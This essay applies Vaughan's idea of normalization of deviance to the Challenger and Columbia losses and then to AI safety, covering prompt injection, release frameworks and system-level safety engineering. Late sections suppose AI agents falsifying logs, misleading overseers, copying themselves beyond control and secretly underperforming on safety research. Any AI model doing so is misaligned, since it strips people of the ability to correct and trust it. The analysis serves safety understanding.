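On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah advised NASA managers in Alabama and Florida not to launch with the seals below 53°F. According to testimony before the Commission, Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be too hard and slow to seal the joint in time, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he didn't have the data. Someone pointed out that a seal had also let soot past on a flight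 at 75°F.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He said a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

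Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. He understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a launch below that. Neither Mulloy nor his superior at Marshall told the officials in charge of the launch about the dispute. The next morning the air was 36°F and the booster joints were about 31°F. A joint in the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

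### What 24 safe flights could prove

If every flight had the same probability *p* of losing the shuttle, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁴. This chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%. The record Mulloy cited was therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with losing roughly one shuttle every eight or nine flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, gave estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle in his personal appendix to its report. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle. Nobody had done nearly enough testing to support the managers' figure or the tiny probabilities in the Therac-25's risk analysis.

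The flight record could not settle the disagreement either. If the engineers were right that about 1 flight in 100 would end in a loss, NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without one. It would have needed about 300 safe flights to rule out the engineers' figure with 95% confidence. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

This arithmetic treats all flights as alike, and Challenger's was far colder than the rest. During the teleconference the managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the twenty warmer ones. (The boosters from one of those twenty sank, so nineteen is the fairer number.)

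These figures cover only the main joints, the kind that failed on Challenger. Nozzle joints suffered damage in warm weather too, which helps explain why the effect of cold was easy to miss. Among the fifteen flights whose main joints had the stronger, 200-pound leak test, damage appeared on all four cold flights and two of the eleven warm ones, so the stronger test does not explain the difference.

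In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted curves relating ring damage to temperature, using the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, and because the statisticians already knew from the accident to examine temperature. But Thiokol and NASA had records before the launch that showed more ring damage at lower temperatures.

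### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case because it looked like misconduct. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that Vaughan changed her mind about halfway through a year of reading the hearings, when she realised that many supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) presents the disaster as a mistake that grew out of ordinary procedure.

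Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard because no disaster has followed. The deviance in her account is mainly technical, a booster that did not perform as its designers had predicted. Engineers found damage and formally recorded it as a possible danger. They then analysed it, reviewers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When damage appeared again, the engineers compared it with what had been accepted last time, so the limit on acceptable damage moved a long way without anyone deciding to move it that far.

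The people closest to the boosters shared a belief that the joint was an acceptable risk, which Vaughan calls their work-group culture. Production pressure made it hard to reopen the question, because NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that would largely pay for itself through frequent flights. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that engineers also worked under a norm that only rigorous, quantitative arguments counted in launch decisions. As long as they had numbers in favour of flying, they could not interrupt the schedule on a hunch to run the tests that might have supported it.

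Diane Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's divisions and reporting lines keep people from seeing the whole problem, even when nobody is hiding it. In February 1985, Mulloy's 18-page briefing on O-ring damage named cold as a factor. By the time the subject reached the top-level review, it had become a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

Normalization differs from both knowingly breaking rules and taking a calculated gamble. NASA's waivers were official decisions by people who thought the joint was safe. Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison in its *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, because a player knows that the next shot may kill.

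Normalization is harder to distinguish from relaxing a standard for good reason. NASA had calculations and tests, and engineers often learn that a part can tolerate more than they first assumed. But good evidence for a looser standard has to explain the deviation, and engineers have to be willing to tighten the standard again when a prediction fails. The ring that lost 0.171 inches showed that 0.090 was not a maximum, but Marshall changed the leak test and kept flying.

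### Were the engineers simply overruled?

Boisjoly and McDonald described a more direct failure, in which engineers warned managers and were overruled. The Commission largely agreed, concluding that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

According to Vaughan, the Thiokol engineers who objected that night had recommended earlier flights despite the damage. She also reports that some engineers favoured launching, but the Commission called only opponents to testify. She adds that nobody spoke when Marshall asked for final comments after the private discussion, so people at the other two sites did not know that the engineers in Utah still objected. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the Utah room had spoken in favour of launching, which is consistent with Vaughan's account if the supporters kept quiet.

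Vaughan's theory explains the five years before the launch better than the night before it. By then several engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal, and they said so. Vaughan acknowledges that Marshall's managers intimidated them, and Lund's testimony about having to prove the danger fits the engineers' account well. Her claim that NASA managers followed every launch decision rule is also too strong. The Commission found that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which did not know about this one.

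### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. NASA had known for years that foam came off the fuel tank, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board used Vaughan's concept to explain why the agency kept flying the shuttle.

The designers had expected neither foam strikes nor burned seals. After repeated flights with only minor damage, NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem and labelled them "in-family", meaning within its experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier strikes from the same part of the tank, and later postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight. The board concluded that NASA had tolerated the foam "without sufficient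 engineering justification". Columbia is arguably the purer case of normalization because the board found no series of memos expressing growing concern, as there had been before Challenger.

The chapter that compares the two accidents is not independent support for the theory, because Vaughan largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. The chapter also states that NASA downgraded the booster joint from its most critical category to the category for parts with a backup. The official change in 1982 was the reverse, although some later documents kept the old label.

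### Trusting AI agents because nothing has happened

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red. He is concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a language model will read. The model may follow those instructions instead of the user's. Rehberger argues that a language model is therefore an untrusted part of any system, yet companies increasingly let its output trigger consequential actions without a person checking. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies mistake the lack of a successful attack for security.

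In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), a short response to the essay, the software developer Simon Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing financial loss. He had worried about this for some time.

The statistical part of Rehberger's argument is sound, and it is stronger for AI agents than for the shuttle. If an agent completes 1,000 similar tasks without harm, the calculation above gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of harm per task. But if nobody attacked the agent during those tasks, the result provides almost no evidence about what would happen in an attack. Attackers can also wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing.

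His claim about how companies think needs different evidence. Vaughan had years of flight reviews in which the same group accepted increasingly severe damage. To show normalization at an AI company, a researcher would need similar records of staff noticing a danger and then reclassifying it as acceptable. Fast adoption isn't enough evidence, because it could also come from ignorance or from a deliberate bet that the benefits outweigh the losses.

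Willison also summarises the concept as organisations getting away with "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". The part about ignoring protocols is close to the explanation Vaughan abandoned. The difference matters because stricter enforcement does little good where people are already following rules that permit the risk.

### Is there a standard to deviate from?

Vaughan's concept can apply to AI even though the field has no settled safety standard equivalent to the rule that a seal must not burn. The concept requires only that an organisation had a standard of its own, and NASA's was its designers' prediction. AI developers also have standards they can deviate from. Security engineers have long treated outside input as untrusted, and several AI developers have published conditions that they say a model must meet before release.

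OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one such document. The 2023 version stated that OpenAI would release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

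The stated reason for this exception is competition. A rival's release is not evidence that a safeguard was unnecessary, and OpenAI did not cite a run of harmless releases. The revision is therefore closer to a trade-off that the company announced in advance than to normalization of deviance. It would become comparable to Mulloy's six waivers if OpenAI used the exception, saw no disaster, and took that as a reason to use it again.

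## Do lessons from engineering accidents transfer to AI?

Comparing Mulloy's waivers with a release rule at OpenAI makes sense only if what went wrong at NASA can go wrong in much the same way at an AI company. Writers who think it can rely on an argument with four steps:

1. The accidents came from the whole system and not from one broken part.
2. AI systems in use share the features that mattered in those accidents.
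3. AI has no difference that undoes the lesson.
4. Model evaluation therefore cannot by itself establish safety.

### The case for transfer

Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs make the fullest case that lessons from engineering accidents transfer to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry, replacing speed with AUC ("area under the curve"), a common score for how well a model tells categories apart. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and describe how each appears in AI.

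| Lesson | A disaster they cite | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | NASA lost track of the temperatures at which Challenger could safely fly | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Soviet leaders hurried the construction of nuclear plants before Chernobyl | Companies speak of an "AI race" and ship test versions as infrastructure |
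| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed a risk model after it gave an unwelcome result | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | At Chernobyl, on their reading, no specific part failed | Developers rely on filters and on certificates for models |
| Kicking the can | The safety driver took the blame when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian | A "human in the loop" takes on the liability |

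Only one of these lessons is about components. The others are about how organisations notice, reward and report risk. AI companies are organisations too, which is the simplest argument for the second step. But the last column mostly describes industry habits rather than accidents those habits caused.

One of the examples does involve real harm. A machine learning model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States used each patient's past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still underestimated them. The model is a better example than the Therac-25 of a reliable component in a harmful system.

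*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches real cases to three of the technical safety problems in a well-known 2016 list. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but had come to rely on the automation. The third case, IBM's Watson cancer adviser, was a failed product rather than an accident, because no doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients.

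Raji and Dobbe overstate their evidence when they conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such cases to a technical malfunction. In both crashes the software failed to recognise what was in front of the car, and better detection might have saved a life. They also present Uber's poor safety culture as the official cause, but the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and linked the contributing factors to the company's culture. Their three cases were chosen to fit three definitions, so they can't show what is typical. The crashes support a more modest version of the first step, that a component failed and the rest of the system did not stop the failure from becoming an accident. This version also fits the Therac-25.

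### STAMP, a way to analyse the whole system

Engineers need a method for studying a whole system, and several of these writers recommend Leveson's. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* sets out STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures and tried to make each part more reliable. STAMP treats safety as a control problem, and explains an accident by the lack of anything enforcing a necessary limit on the system's behaviour. In testimony on offshore drilling, included in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson gave the example of Challenger, where the O-ring did not control the release of gas from the joint.

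The control structure includes people and institutions as well as machines. A regulator constrains a company, managers constrain engineers, and an operator or program constrains a physical process. Dobbe's four requirements for control, which include feedback and an accurate model, apply at every level. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* adds the assumption that "blame is the enemy of safety", so analysts ask how the whole structure allowed a loss before asking who made a mistake.

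STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding hazards before an accident. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the system's control structure and search it for actions or gaps in feedback that could produce a hazard. Then they add a constraint or, preferably, redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise. For the PocketOS deletion, the loss would be the customers' bookings, and the hazard would be that one command can erase live data immediately and permanently. The constraint would be a delay before any deletion becomes final. Analysts could add this delay without predicting why an agent might send the command.

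*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to two AI systems. One used machine learning to monitor prescription drugs, and the other was a face recognition system used in criminal justice. In both, the researchers found previously unrecognised hazards arising from the way people and technology interact. So STPA can reveal new hazards in AI systems, but this does not show that using it prevents harm. Kroll and colleagues list as open questions whether the usefulness of STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, carries over to AI, and whether it needs changes for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures.

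### Hindsight and the submarines

The argument that whole systems cause accidents relies heavily on evidence from disasters, and investigators read old memos already knowing which warning mattered. Kroll and colleagues write that the risks behind such catastrophes were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". But large projects produce many warnings, and investigators do not count the ones that came to nothing. Hurry and commercial pressure are also common in organisations that never have a major accident. Studying only accidents repeats the mistake of the managers who, on the eve of Challenger's launch, compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings.

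One reply is to study successes such as SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme that Leveson cites. The navy created it in June 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that a failed pipe joint had probably flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints and found 14% of them substandard, a rate that implies more than 400 substandard joints in the whole vessel.

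Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and only one in the forty years that followed. At the old rate, the navy would have expected to lose about 13 in those forty years. If losses were independent, the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 in 43,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the programme is not the only alternative, because the earlier period included two world wars and many older types of submarine. The count is also uncertain. Cox (2018) warns in *H-019-3*, a navy history of submarine accidents, that the total depends on choices such as whether to include vessels that the navy raised and returned to service.

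Accounts conflict about USS Scorpion, the one US submarine lost after the SUBSAFE programme began. It sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan said that Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified and that the evidence pointed to causes the programme would not have addressed. Leveson testified that the United States had lost no submarine since the programme began, which is wrong as worded. Kroll and colleagues, citing a 2012 work by Leveson, call Scorpion the only ship covered by the programme to be lost. They blame the navy for cutting safety-critical work from an overhaul to return the submarine to service sooner.

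The navy's account of Scorpion's status and theirs could both be right if the programme was supposed to cover Scorpion but the shortened overhaul left it uncertified. The programme's record of losing no certified submarines would then exclude one that lacked a certificate because the navy was in a hurry. The record would still fairly reflect what the technical rules achieved, but it would make the programme as a whole look better than it was. The two accounts of the cause of the loss are harder to reconcile.

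SUBSAFE offers clearer evidence that standards drift. Reviews in the mid-1980s found an "unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Challenger's loss made the effort more urgent, but no submarine loss had led the reviewers to the problem, so hindsight can't explain their finding. Nobody knows, though, whether the complacency would have caused a loss.

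Hazard analysis is a second reply to the objection that these lessons depend on hindsight, because engineers do it before an accident happens. As *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues, engineers usually cannot predict every way an accident might happen in a complex system, but they can prevent whole classes of accident by dealing with the hazards.

### Components without a specification

SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose: to keep water out of a submarine and ensure that the submarine can recover if it floods. Inspectors can test a weld against a written standard and keep the record for the life of the vessel. AI developers have much less to inspect, which is the main objection to the claim that AI shares the features that mattered in earlier accidents.

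*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides traditional safety engineering into eight stages. Engineers describe the environment, decide what the system should do in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it meets the requirements, and assemble the evidence into a documented case for its safety. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures to the requirements and cite MCAS, with its single sensor, as an especially bad example.

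Engineers struggle to specify and verify how a learned model works. If the model is general-purpose, the first five stages are difficult too, because its developer does not know where customers will use it.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a conventional component has a written specification of what it must do, whereas a learned component has a set of training examples, which can never cover every input. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. Mathematical verification does not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to depend on testing. They must assume that the unfamiliar cases in their tests are representative of those the system will meet later, which they cannot check before release.

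Testing alone supports only modest claims about reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* is about 50%. Catastrophic failures of an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers can justify such a figure because they also understand the design. If inspection has made them 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. They can then extend the prediction as the aircraft accumulate hours in service. Developers of an opaque AI model lack the initial confidence that this reasoning requires.

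AI companies therefore can't simply copy aviation's methods, but the same difficulty is a reason to put more safeguards outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and surrounding it with simpler checks that engineers do understand, much as independent circuits protected patients from errors in the Therac-20's software. They assign the first five stages to the company that builds each application, since it knows how the application will be used.

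Outside checks work best when the dangerous action is easy to recognise, such as deleting a database. A check on a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes more machine learning. A check on a language model that is rewriting an essay may be unable to tell whether the user is a non-native speaker improving their English or a student committing plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that assurance will be weaker in such cases.

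Safety experts also disagree about which safeguards help. One school, associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, warns that added controls make a system more complex and so create new risks. Leveson answers that controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to write assurance cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, but Leveson warned in her testimony that these can replace safety work. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. AI developers who want to learn from safety engineering will have to take sides in some of its disputes.

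### A component that can act on its overseers

A capable AI agent might influence the people responsible for it, which the Therac-25, MCAS and the O-rings could not do. It could falsify the logs its operator relies on, mislead the people who decide what to do about it, or copy itself to computers they do not control. Companies could also use AI to lobby against regulation, or to replace so many researchers that few people remain to notice and report a problem. Each of these would damage the control structure that STAMP describes. Safety engineering then becomes partly a security problem, because a safeguard against random faults may not stop an agent that searches for a way around it.

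Safety engineers already deal with companies that influence their overseers, as people at Boeing did when they played down MCAS. But the MCAS software could not influence overseers itself.

A model might also perform differently depending on what it is told its work is for. If it did worse on safety research than on other tasks and did not disclose this, its test score on a task described one way might not predict its performance when the task is described another way. Safeguards outside the model could also miss the difference, because deliberately poor work can look like an ordinary mistake.

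Some AI failures may also allow no second try. The navy created SUBSAFE after losing Thresher, and Boeing redesigned MCAS after two crashes, but nobody could learn from a failure that permanently ended human control. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that recovering after failure does not directly apply as a strategy for existential or irreversible risks. They suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses early. The Challenger and 737 MAX accidents both followed near misses that people could have used this way. Near misses would be harder to find in a model that conceals its behaviour.

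Kroll and colleagues reply that AI is not exceptional, because engineers have long dealt with baffling behaviour in ordinary machines. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules then read the same sensors differently. Kroll and colleagues also point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep complex, constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", a tolerable amount of failure, and teams can delay new features when a service exceeds it.

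They also reject existential-risk framings, which treat AI as a disaster in itself or focus on hypothetical future inventions. They argue that these framings distract from how risk arises in real systems.

Site reliability engineering is good evidence against the claim that software changes too quickly for safety discipline. It does less to address the worry about AI agents, which, unlike web services, might try to influence the engineers who set their error budgets. The method also assumes that some failures are acceptable, which is why Kroll and colleagues distinguish it from safety. Their rejection of existential risk is mainly a view about where attention should go, and it gives little reason to rule out people losing control of AI.

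### A weak and a strong conclusion

The weak form of the conclusion about model evaluation is that testing a model cannot by itself establish that a system built on it is safe. The strong form is that work on models is not safety work at all.

Some writers criticize technical efforts to make AI models safe but still consider some work on models necessary. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque models (making them behave as intended) "an intractable problem" and urge people to stop trying. But they also describe improvements to models as "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. Kroll and colleagues complain that many technical approaches confuse safety with better functioning, but they also say that testable properties of models are necessary for responsible design.

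A single accurate model that does harm is enough to establish the weak form, and the model that used costs to measure illness is one. The objection about hindsight therefore hardly affects the weak form. The lack of a specification strengthens it, because it limits what can be established by testing. A model that performed differently depending on the stated purpose of a task would strengthen it further.

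The strong form depends on a claim about where most of the danger lies, which a collection of accidents cannot settle. It also leaves out how much outside safeguards can depend on models. If a check needs machine learning to recognise a pedestrian, better machine learning makes the check safer. The National Academies report therefore calls for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their intended use. And if an AI agent can get around its safeguards, the whole system's safety depends partly on whether training has made the agent likely to do so.
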